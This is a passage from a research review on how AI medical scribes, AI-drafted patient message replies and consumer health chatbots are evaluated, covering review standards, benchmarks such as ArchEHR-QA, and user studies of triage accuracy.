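For the main experiment, the team drew 115 of the 565 notes. The sample contained 1,295 suspected errors that had passed the importance filter. Claude Opus 5 had already reviewed these suspected errors under the strict instruction, and it reviewed them again with the same evidence and settings but a lenient instruction.

Under the strict instruction, the model had to reject a suspected error when unsure, when the difference was clinically unimportant, or when the note's wording was a paraphrase, a normal convention of note-writing or a justified inference. Under the lenient instruction, it had to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the point corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable.

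Claude Opus 5 upheld 121 of the suspected errors under the strict instruction (9.3%) and 1,023 under the lenient one (79.0%). The lenient review kept everything that the strict one had upheld. The team had also stored each model's separate verdicts from the original audit, so they could work out what either model would have reported alone:

| Reviewer | Instruction | Suspected errors upheld | Notes with at least one | Omissions, as a share of upheld errors |
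|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 settling disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

The 115 notes had about 11 suspected errors each, so a reviewer that upholds four in five will find something in nearly every note.

The error rate also depended on which model reviewed the notes. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 alone would have reported errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 alone. The reported rate of 31.3%, which came from both models with GPT-5.4 as a tiebreaker, is close to what Claude Opus 5 would have found alone because GPT-5.4 agreed with it in about two-thirds of the disagreements. A team that used only GPT-5.5 might have reported errors in half of all notes.

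Fox and colleagues think that another model might uphold more than 79% of the errors under the lenient instruction, since GPT-5.5 upheld more than Claude Opus 5 did under the strict one. But Claude Opus 5 had proposed all of these errors itself and rated them as important, so in the lenient review it was largely judging whether its own findings were worth fixing. A reviewer that had not proposed the errors might uphold fewer of them.

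The instruction also affected some types of error much more than others. The strict panel of models upheld 4.3% of the complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. Strict review upheld Scribe A's suspected errors far less often than the other products', a gap of about 4.5 times. Under the lenient instruction, the gap shrank to 1.2 times, and Scribes B and C swapped places in the ranking.

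### Why omissions were only 23% of the errors

In the scribe audits by Biro and colleagues, Anderson and colleagues, and Kernberg and colleagues, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of errors. In Fox and colleagues' audit they made up 23.1%. The scribes may not have left out any less, because the strict standard was much harder on complaints about omissions:

| Type of suspected error | Reviewed | Upheld |
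|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measurement | 115 | 32.2% |
| Invented content | 395 | 24.6% |
| Missing fact | 1,284 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility written as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |

A reviewer can settle a complaint about a dose by checking the transcript. A complaint about a missing fact also requires a judgement that the fact belonged in the note, so a reviewer told to reject anything arguable will usually reject it. If the models had upheld complaints about missing facts as often as complaints about invented content, omissions would have made up about 44% of all findings.

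To see why the models rejected so many omissions, the team had GPT-5.5 classify 40 of the rejections. In 17 cases the fact was not important enough, in nine that kind of note did not need it, and in ten it appeared elsewhere in the note. This panel accepted a fact anywhere in the note, but other researchers count it as missing if it is not in the section where it belongs.

GPT-5.5 marked the panel's judgment as wrong in three of the 40 cases. The physician on the team reviewed those three without knowing how GPT-5.5 had marked them and agreed with the panel each time.

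Review standards probably do not explain the whole gap between 23% and the other audits' figures. Biro and colleagues' reviewers applied one standard to two products and found very different omission shares, so products differ as well. In Fox and colleagues' experiment, changing the reviewing model shifted the omission share by about 12 percentage points, and changing the instruction shifted it by even less. The rest of the gap could come from the products, the consultations, or how hard each team looked for missing facts.

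An error type's share of all errors is also hard to compare, because it depends on how many other errors the reviewers count. If a scribe starts inventing names, its omission share falls even if it leaves out as much as before.

The share of notes with at least one omission avoids this problem. It was 15.4% in Fox and colleagues' audit (confidence interval 12.0% to 19.0%) and 18% in Taylor and colleagues' pilot. The match is reassuring but may be partly luck, because the physicians in the pilot worked from memory, while the models in the audit had full transcripts and a strict rule.

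### Two companies' results

Two documentation software companies have also shown how much the standard matters. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), from Augnito's research group, had one language model write SOAP notes from 100 transcripts and a second check every claim in the notes.

The checking model marked 35.2% of claims as hallucinations when instructed to flag anything that nobody had explicitly said. The researchers then instructed it to accept paraphrases, equivalent drug names and reasonable medical inferences, and to look for support in all four sections of the note. They also let it look up terms in medical reference sources. The rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators had found. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the wording.

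In the sample consultation, the literal instructions led the checker to flag correct statements as errors. The patient said he took Zestril, and the note listed lisinopril, which is the same drug, but the checker labeled this a hallucination. It also flagged "nausea without emesis", although the patient had said he felt sick but had not vomited.

Other claims in the same note are harder to defend. The patient has burning stomach pain and has taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months. The doctor orders tests, including one for a bacterium that can cause ulcers, but never names a diagnosis. The note lists "Peptic ulcer disease" without the word "probable", and the more generous checker accepted this as a valid inference. The diagnosis may well be right, but the doctor was still investigating.

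The generous checker also accepted a plan to consider referring the patient to a stomach specialist if the symptoms persist, which the doctor never mentioned. Williams and colleagues' reviewers called follow-up advice in GPT-4's summaries a hallucination when it was not in the record. The sample note also gives the patient a "15 pack-year" smoking history, equivalent to a pack a day for 15 years, but he said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years.

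Vachhani and colleagues conclude that the generous standard is the right one, largely because its result is close to the human annotators'. But two reviewers can each flag about 10% of claims without flagging the same ones. Augnito also benefits from a standard that makes this kind of software look better.

Bergman and colleagues (2026), whose preprint Fox and colleagues describe, compared their employer's AI notes with clinicians' notes for 385 simulated consultations in five countries. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without its help found errors in 6.2% of the same notes. The clinicians may have applied a more forgiving standard or overlooked errors, and the two rates alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

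A second preprint by Bergman and colleagues makes it harder to treat clinicians as the final authority. Ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in notes were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a kappa-like scale.

### Choosing a standard

Under a strict standard, a model is told to reject a complaint for any defensible reason, so the company that made the scribe cannot easily dismiss the complaints it upholds as quibbles. A strict standard also produces a list of errors short enough for someone to act on. In the experiment, the strict panel upheld about one error per note and the lenient reviewer about nine. A test that finds fault with 97% of notes does little to help a clinic decide which ones to read closely.

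But the strict standard also discarded errors that could harm patients. Claude Opus 5 rated 2,014 of the 5,898 suspected errors as highly important, and the panel still rejected 1,697 of these. In one rejected case, a doctor had explained the kind of rash that can signal meningitis, which does not fade under pressure. The note implied that the patient had this rash, although it also described a rash that did fade.

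Fox and colleagues mixed 13 of these rejected complaints into the findings that the two clinicians checked. Neither clinician knew which were which, and they judged all 13 to be real errors. This suggests that practising clinicians are closer to the lenient standard than to the strict one. However, the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, either because nearly all were real errors or because clinicians tend to agree when asked whether a complaint is valid. The same doubt applies to their approval of the 618 findings.

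The lenient standard is closer to what a doctor needs before signing a note, since correcting a minor fault takes a few seconds and missing a serious one can hurt someone. A strict standard is better for public claims about how often products fail, as long as readers understand that the result is a minimum. A comparison of two scribes should, above all, use the same standard, reviewer and consultations for both.

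Companies' published figures rarely allow this. Fox and colleagues cite one vendor's claim that its notes capture 90.2% of the relevant information, a figure that counts only major or critical gaps as defects. They also report that NHS England requires clinics to obtain a supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but that no standard exists for calculating it.

Fox and colleagues work for Composo, which stands to gain if clinics examine suppliers' error rates more closely. They used none of the company's products in the audit, and have released their instructions, their findings and the program that runs the process. They have not released the scribes' notes, because of the scribe products' terms of service, so outsiders can check the findings only against the transcripts.

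A clinic could run the same process on its own consultations. The audit cost about $530 in model fees. The clinic would need permission to send patients' data to the companies that run the models, and enough notes to estimate the error rate precisely. The 115 notes in the experiment gave an error rate of 27.8% with a confidence interval from 20.5% to 36.6%, which is too wide to distinguish between two scribes whose true rates are ten percentage points apart.

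## Drafted replies to patients' messages

Reviewers can check a note against its transcript, but they can check only part of a reply to a patient against the medical record. Most researchers have therefore asked clinicians to rate the replies, or measured how much of a draft clinicians change before sending it. The results range from very favorable to discouraging, depending largely on where the messages came from and what the researchers compared the drafts with.

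### Strangers' questions on a public forum

The best-known comparison is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), which drew 195 questions at random from a Reddit forum where volunteers with verified medical credentials answer the public. Each question had a physician's answer from October 2022. That December, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the researchers put the same questions to it, when it ran on GPT-3.5. Three health professionals then judged each pair of answers without knowing which was ChatGPT's.

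The evaluators preferred the chatbot's answer to the physician's in 78.6% of 585 judgements. They rated 78.5% of the chatbot's answers good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians'. They rated 45.1% of the chatbot's answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

The chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' answers averaged 52. When the researchers looked only at the longest quarter of the physicians' answers, the preference for the chatbot fell to 62%. Length therefore explains only part of the preference.

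One person asked about a cough that had lasted three or four weeks. The physician suggested a decongestant, and possibly an inhaler if the cough was worse at night. The chatbot recommended fluids, a humidifier and a visit to a health professional. Two of the three evaluators preferred the physician's answer. Neither the physician nor the chatbot asked which medicines the person took, so neither answer would have identified the cause of Anna's cough.

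The study could not show that ChatGPT was safe. Neither ChatGPT nor the physicians had the patients' medical records, and the evaluators, who were co-authors of the paper, did not score accuracy separately. The physicians were volunteers writing to strangers they would never treat, so their short replies are weak evidence of what a patient's own clinic would send.

Newer models' answers to forum questions are still rated well above physicians' answers. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors judged answers to Reddit health questions on ten qualities. More than 90% of ratings were favourable for Gemini 2.5 Pro on nine of the ten qualities and for GPT-5 on seven. At least 45% of ratings of the physicians' replies were unfavourable on nine of the ten.

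Ratings of empathy also depend on who readers think wrote the answer. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the forum comparison with a large group of online participants, who again found the chatbot more empathetic. They gave the highest empathy ratings to chatbot answers labeled as a physician's. Portal replies normally go out under a clinician's name, so patients are likely to find a drafted reply more empathetic than they would if they thought a chatbot wrote it.

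AI drafts had a smaller advantage over human replies when researchers tested them on real portal messages. In the 2024 paper *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, primary-care physicians rated AI drafts about the same as staff replies for information and higher for communication. The raters often disagreed with one another, and physicians may have answered harder messages than other staff did.

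### Simulated cancer patients

In *The effect of using a large language model to respond*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) had clinicians edit drafted replies, as portal software now does. In 2023 they used GPT-4 to generate 100 fictional cancer patients, each with a short medical history and a question about a symptom, and an oncologist corrected the cases. Six radiation oncologists first answered 26 messages each in their own words, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send.

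According to *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, the hospital group Mass General Brigham's own account of the study, 58% of the drafts were acceptable without editing. But in 11 of the 156 assessments (7.1%), the physicians judged that the draft could cause severe harm if left unedited, and in one assessment they judged that it could cause death.

Most of the dangerous drafts got the medical facts right but misjudged the urgency. A draft can list every cause of breathlessness correctly and still do harm if it suggests raising it at the next appointment. GPT-4's drafts were less likely than the physicians' own replies to tell the patient to come in or say what the clinician would do, and more likely to offer general education and self-care advice.

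The physicians' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts averaged 169, and the drafts averaged 160 after physicians edited them. The content of the edited replies was much closer to the drafts than to what physicians wrote unaided. Physicians also agreed more about what to include when they edited drafts than when they wrote unaided, with a kappa of 0.52 compared with 0.10.

Chen and colleagues see a possible benefit in this, because patients would get more consistent and informative replies. They also worry that the physicians adopted the model's assessment of the patient instead of using its wording to express their own. Two physicians who edit the same draft will tend to agree even if the draft is wrong, so the higher kappa is not evidence of better advice. The simulation also can't show how much harm would have reached patients, because the 7.1% describes the drafts before editing.

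### Drafts in working clinics

Epic's health-record software can now draft a reply to each incoming patient message, and the clinician can start from the draft or from a blank page. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of such drafts, most of them simulations. In three of the live trials, all from 2024, clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In the trial where they used 17.5%, they sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

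Clinicians in these trials did not clearly save time. In one, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer messages. In the trial with 20% use, response times did not change either, but clinicians' scores for workload and exhaustion fell, possibly because drafts made replies easier to start.

Usage rates also depend on what counts as "using" a draft. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) report that 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital sent 919 replies over 16 weeks in 2024 and began 58% of them from the GPT-4 draft. In more than half of those cases, the clinicians replaced nearly all the text, perhaps because some had opened the draft by mistake. Only about a quarter of all the replies kept more than a tenth of the draft.

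| Typical (median) time per reply | Blank page | Draft, more than a tenth kept |
|---|---|---|
| Reading before starting to reply | 34 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Writing or editing | 88 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Total | 157 seconds | 153 seconds |

Clinicians saved time on writing but spent it reading the drafts, and the difference in total time was small enough to be due to chance. Use of the drafts ranged from 21% of replies in oncology to all replies in orthopaedics, although every department had the same prompts.

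In one exchange from the study, a patient recovering from norovirus, a stomach infection, asked when to send in a stool sample. The draft reply was to wait until three weeks after the symptoms. The clinician added that four weeks would be better for the planned test, explained what would happen if the result was high, and wished the patient a quick recovery.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies, and better prompts raised the rate from 12% to 20%. Turnaround time fell by 6.76%, or about 20 seconds a message according to NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*.

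The system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that never got a reply, such as thank-you notes. There were therefore four unneeded drafts for every message that got a reply, so a five-second glance at each would cancel a saving of 20 seconds per reply. Physicians in the study preferred short drafts and support staff preferred more empathetic ones, which may partly explain why a single set of prompts suits few people.

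### How much a clinician would change

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, built an automatic test of how much editing a model's draft would need, using portal messages from a rural American health system. A judge model looks in the draft for each sentence of a clinician's own reply to the same message. Recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft contains, and precision is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep. The F1 score combines the two.

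Suppose Anna's doctor would write three sentences about her knee. The first tells her to avoid ibuprofen while taking losartan, the second tells her to use paracetamol instead, and the third asks whether the knee is hot or swollen. If a six-sentence draft contains the first two but not the third, its recall is 2/3, its precision is 2/6, and its F1 is 0.44.

Real drafts did worse. The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt describing the usual elements of a good reply, had a precision of 0.20, a recall of 0.43 and an F1 of 0.26. The researchers interpret this as a 26% reduction in editing. An open model with eight billion parameters, which they trained on the clinic's messages, had an F1 of 0.25.

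Clinicians also score low on this test. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the F1 was 0.24. Clinicians differ so much in what they choose to tell a patient that nobody can score much higher without knowing who will sign the reply. The test therefore measures how closely a draft matches one clinician's habits and doesn't show much about whether the draft is good. The researchers conclude that models need to be adapted to individual clinicians.

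The 26% figure probably understates how much of a draft clinicians would keep, because it is based on the assumption that they would insist on the reply they would have written alone. In Chen and colleagues' study, oncologists kept most of the text even when a draft was very different from their own reply. But this is also a risk, because they may be accepting the model's judgement.

The researchers' analysis of content is more useful for finding faults. They sorted what clinicians write into eight themes and counted how often each appeared. The models in this table are small open ones, so larger models may behave differently:

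| Share of replies that include | Clinicians | Models without adaptation | Models after training on the themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 85% | 94% | 99% |
| A question about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| A question about medicines | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| A treatment plan | 19% | 82% | 31% |
| Practical details, such as clinic policy | 56% | 59% | 36% |
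| Arrangements for further contact or care | 45% | 78% | 83% |
| What to do if things get worse | 22% | 18% | 25% |

Without adaptation, the models assessed the patient and proposed treatment in more than 80% of replies, and almost never asked a question. Clinicians often asked for more information before giving an assessment or proposing treatment.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman on a drug for acid reflux who wrote that she was constantly nauseated. The drafted reply suggested that she might need to change her diet because of the medicine. The physician deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant. A rater who scored the draft for accuracy and kindness might have given it good marks.

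The university's article also says that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than writing their own replies. The study did not measure time, so this is a guess, though the Dutch and New York results suggest that any time savings are small.

Results from a study at the Mayo Clinic were much more favourable. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, compared Epic's drafts with those of two systems that the clinic runs itself. In the clinic's systems, a small model searches the patient's record and the radiation-treatment database, then GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the reply. Six clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages from early 2026 without knowing the source.

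| | Epic | GPT-4.1 system | Gemini 2.5 Pro system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 4.27 | 4.39 |
| Editing needed (1 = none, 4 = major) | 2.38 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| Ratings of "no editing needed" | about 28% | about 70% | about 70% |

Two models from different companies scored almost the same, which suggests that the clinic's record search and prompts mattered more than the choice of model. Epic's software also receives some information from the record, but less than the clinic's systems can look up. Its drafts became less complete as messages got harder, while those from the clinic's two systems hardly changed.

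The 70% and Seegmiller and colleagues' 26% measure different things. Cao and colleagues asked clinicians whether they would change a draft in front of them, while Seegmiller and colleagues measured how far a draft differed from a reply written without it. Clinicians will often accept a fluent, sensible draft even if they would have written something else.

The Mayo result has other limits. Ratings differed least on correctness, which was also where raters agreed least (weighted kappa of 0.25, compared with 0.61 for empathy). The researchers had removed messages that depended on earlier conversations, attached images, or live information such as appointment schedules. They caution that checking a draft against the record takes time even if the clinician changes nothing, and that they did not establish clinical safety.

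### Planted errors

Logs of edited drafts cannot show whether clinicians catch mistakes, because a draft sent unchanged may have been correct or may contain an error the clinician missed. Researchers can test this by planting errors in the drafts and counting how many remain in the replies clinicians send.

Biro and colleagues ran such an experiment with physicians reviewing drafted portal messages. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, whereas the LLM judges in Fox and colleagues' own benchmark did not. A physician reading a draft about chest pain may expect advice on when to call an ambulance and notice that it is missing.

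Equal rates can still be low, however. A clinician who catches 80% of errors will catch all of five errors only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), assuming that each is equally hard to spot. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, 7% of drafts could cause severe harm. At that rate, 1,000 drafts would include about 70 dangerous ones, and a review that caught 80% of them would miss 14. Neither rate comes from a live clinic, but the calculation shows why testing drafts alone cannot establish whether a messaging system is safe.

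### ArchEHR-QA: answers with evidence from the record

The studies above rely on clinicians' opinions or on a single clinician's reply. ArchEHR-QA, a benchmark from the US National Library of Medicine, adds an answer key for the part of a reply that should come from the patient's record. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes the benchmark's 134 cases, which involve patients who had been in intensive care or an emergency department.

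No public collection contains patients' questions together with their own records, so the researchers took real questions about hospital stays from an online health forum and searched anonymised hospital records for a patient whose case matched. Sometimes they changed a detail in the question, such as "mother" to "father", to fit the record. They labelled every sentence in an excerpt from the record as essential to the answer, supplementary or not relevant. Clinicians reviewed the labels and wrote a reference answer of about 75 words.

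In one case, a relative asks why surgeons operated on a 59-year-old man with an aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. The two essential sentences in his record state that he arrived with a ruptured aneurysm and that surgeons immediately repaired it with a tube graft. A third, supplementary sentence mentions that his heart stopped twice during the operation.

A system must answer in at most 75 words and cite the sentences it used. It gets two scores:

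- Factuality is the F1 score of its citations against the essential sentences.
- Relevance is the average of six automatic scores, including ROUGE, BERTScore and MEDCON, that compare its answer with the clinician's.

The overall score is the average of the two. In the aneurysm case, a model cited all three sentences. It found both essential ones, so its recall was 100%, but the supplementary citation lowered its precision to 67% and its F1 to 80%. The clinician's reference answer cites the same three sentences and would also score 80%.

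Soni and Demner-Fushman tested three open models on 100 cases. The best overall result, 42.3%, came from Llama 4 when it wrote the answer first and added the citations afterwards. It scored 51.8% for factuality and 32.7% for relevance, and it cited 47.6% of the essential sentences.

As a baseline, the researchers tested a simple program that copied the sentences most similar to the question instead of having a language model write an answer. It scored 38.2% overall, ahead of several of the language-model versions. Relevance scores differed little between methods, ranging from 30.0% to 33.8%. As with BRIDGE's scores for replies to patients, comparing wording with a single human answer seems to reveal little about quality.

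The labels also depend on judgement. Clinicians who reviewed the first set of labels kept 77% of them, and a second reviewer kept 85% of the clinicians' versions. In both reviews, the most common change was from essential to supplementary, which directly affects the factuality score.

The researchers' reading of the best and worst answers is more informative about typical errors:

- One answer correctly said that the patient had antibiotics for pneumonia, but added that a chest X-ray had shown low oxygen levels, which an X-ray cannot do.
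- Another left out a thoracentesis, a procedure to drain fluid from around the lungs.
- A third told the patient that the record gave no particular order for taking the medicines, although it described a dexamethasone taper, a gradual reduction in the dose of a steroid.
- Some answers cited the right sentences but misreported them. The factuality score cannot detect this, because it checks only which sentences a system cites.

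Thirty teams submitted 76 entries to a 2025 competition based on the dataset. The 2026 edition has 167 cases and divides the work into four tasks, which *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) sets out:

1. Rewrite the patient's question as a clinician would put it, in at most 15 words.
2. Find the smallest set of sentences in the record that supports an answer.
3. Write the answer in at most 75 words, using only the record.
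4. Match each sentence of a given answer to the sentences that support it.

Scoring the tasks separately makes failures easier to trace. A system may choose the wrong evidence but still match evidence to an existing answer well, and a single overall score would hide that. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) reports that the second and third tasks use only 47 test cases. To limit tuning to the test, the organisers withhold the answers and score at most three submissions, according to *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026).

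The 2025 baselines used models now well behind the best available, so current systems would probably find more of the evidence. But the test uses short excerpts, averaging 26 sentences, from which the researchers removed paragraphs with nothing relevant, whereas a portal assistant has to search years of notes.

### What a message test has to supply

A general test of health questions, such as HealthBench, can reward a chatbot for asking Anna which medicines she takes. When she asks her own clinic about ibuprofen, a drafted reply should not ask this, because her record shows that the clinic prescribed losartan five days earlier. A good reply would advise against ibuprofen even if she didn't mention the losartan, and might mention her kidney blood test due next week. The test case therefore has to include her record, and the scoring has to penalise a draft that ignores it.

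A patient's worry may appear in neither the message nor the record. The woman with nausea did not ask whether she was pregnant, and Anna may be asking about ibuprofen because she has already taken it for three days. A test can account for this by letting physicians specify which question a good reply would ask, as HealthBench's rubrics do. Citations to the record cannot capture an unstated worry. In the aneurysm case, the relative's question ended in five question marks, and the clinician explained that the man would have died without the operation. That explanation addresses the relative's apparent doubt, but it gets no credit for factuality because no sentence in the record supports it.

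A clinic can also act on a message, which a chatbot usually cannot. Seegmiller and colleagues found practical details in 56% of clinicians' replies and arrangements for further care in 45%. The unadapted models they tested included such arrangements in 78% of drafts, and someone would have to carry out any that the clinician left in. Yet the Mayo researchers had to exclude messages that required live scheduling information, and ArchEHR-QA contains none. A test could include a short list of free appointments and available staff with each message, and mark down any draft that offers something else.

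## What happens when patients use the answers

Chatbot answers go straight to the person who asked, without the clinician review that drafted portal replies get. More than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT about health, according to an OpenAI count reported in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). Benchmarks score the text of such answers. To find out whether the answers help anyone, researchers have to give them to people and measure what those people understand or decide.

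A chatbot might correctly tell Anna that ramipril can cause a dry cough, that she should see her doctor this week, and that she must get emergency help if her lips swell. Anna may remember only "it's just the tablets". Or she may understand all of it and, if her lips swell on a Sunday, still wait until Monday. Studies therefore need to test separately whether the answer is correct, whether the patient understands it, and whether she makes the right decision. Most measure only one of these.

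### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, examined what people decided to do in imaginary cases after getting a model's advice. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common illnesses and revised each until they agreed on the right level of care. The five levels were self-care, a routine appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that each scenario might involve.

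Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each played the patient in up to two scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the internet before answering. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group supplied 600 responses.

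The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right level of care when given the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using these models did much worse than the models alone. In every chatbot group, at most 34.5% of final answers included a relevant condition, and at most 44.2% gave the right level of care.

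The control group named a relevant condition in about 45% of answers, and its odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The four groups were about equally good at choosing the level of care. Overall, 43% of these choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The two gaps between models and people have different causes. For conditions, the models gave correct answers when tested alone, but the participants who used them did not end up with those answers. For the level of care, the models alone were right only 56% of the time, so even perfect communication would have left many people with the wrong advice. The gap on conditions may be somewhat inflated, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average,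 and a model that lists several has more chances to match.

### Where the conversations broke down

The first drop in the table comes when a model has to get the facts from a participant. It then mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, down from about 95% when it was given the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important facts, and the participant added symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One participant with a gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

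People leave such things out because they don't know what matters, just as Anna might not think to mention ramipril. Some participants narrowed the conversation further by asking yes-or-no questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?"

The second loss came when participants didn't pass on the chatbot's relevant suggestions. Even assuming that every correct final answer came from the chatbot, they passed on a relevant suggestion only about half the time. The chatbots typically offered two or more possible conditions, and 34% of these were on the doctors' list, compared with 38.7% of the conditions that participants wrote down. Participants were therefore barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

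The chatbots also made mistakes. Two began with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the participant gave more details. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. Another recommended that a participant in Britain call a partial American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

In the most serious case, two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the participant who got the right advice had written that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important sign of a bleed, so the model had some reason to treat the messages differently. But a severe headache with a stiff neck can also mean meningitis, and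 the second participant needed urgent help either way.

Participants had little to go on when deciding whether to trust an answer. One explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident", but a chatbot's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), when researchers asked the chatbots how confident they were in their advice, they rated 95.6% of their answers as high-confidence, including all 23 that underestimated an emergency.

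### Why simulated patients did not predict this

Bean and colleagues also tested whether simulated patients, which are much cheaper than recruiting 1,298 people, would have revealed the same problems. They gave GPT-4o each scenario, told it to play a patient without medical knowledge, and had it consult the same three models. Over 300 conversations, the simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did.

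The simulation could not show which model or scenario gave people the most trouble, as it could have if its results had been uniformly too high. When choosing the level of care, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher in scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher. When naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated. The simulated patients were also too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

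Simulated patients probably score higher than the human participants because they are capable language models with the whole scenario in their instructions. They can report the symptoms in order and read all of a long answer. The participants failed mostly at things such a model does well. Telling the model to leave out details at random might lower the scores, but researchers would need data from real people to know which details to drop.

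Exam questions were no better at predicting how well people did when using the models. The researchers picked 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set drawn from medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%.

### Real symptoms and a chatbot that asks questions

The participants in this experiment were healthy people paid £2.25 to act as patients. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and describe it less well. The models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment with current ones. Newer models would probably do better when given the scenarios directly, but Bean and colleagues caution that people using them may not do better.

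The closest newer evidence comes from Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which tested a symptom checker in the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026 with 13,917 people who had symptoms of their own. One version, based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. Four others interviewed the user before suggesting a diagnosis. Two of these worked from the standard questions that doctors learn, such as when the problem began and how severe it is, and the other two let the model choose its questions.

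The researchers checked the chatbot's accuracy against the diagnoses that 1,228 participants reported receiving from a health professional. The versions that interviewed the user were on average 28% more accurate than the version that let the user lead. Whether the questions came from a standard list or from the model made no significant difference. Across the versions, the chatbot's five suggestions included the right diagnosis in 77.7% of cases.

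This suggests that a chatbot can repair much of the first loss by asking questions, and it supports the HealthBench physicians' decision to award points for asking them. But the researchers scored only the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not whether users understood it or went to the right place for care. The second loss, between the chatbot's suggestion and the user's decision, could be as large as before. The accuracy figures also may not hold for milder problems, because more than nine in ten participants reported no diagnosis, perhaps often because they never saw a doctor.

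### ChatGPT Health and urgency

In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), OpenAI announced a dedicated health service on 7 January 2026 that lets users connect their medical records. Two days later, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York began to test how well it judged urgency. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls this the first independent evaluation of the service.

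Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 39 scenarios in two versions, one with test results and examination findings and one with only symptoms and history. They sent each version 16 times, changing the patient's race and sex, any obstacle to getting care, and whether the message contained a remark that might sway the answer. That made 1,248 messages, each in a new conversation. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters:

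- A: monitor the problem at home.
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks.
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.
- D: go to the emergency department now.

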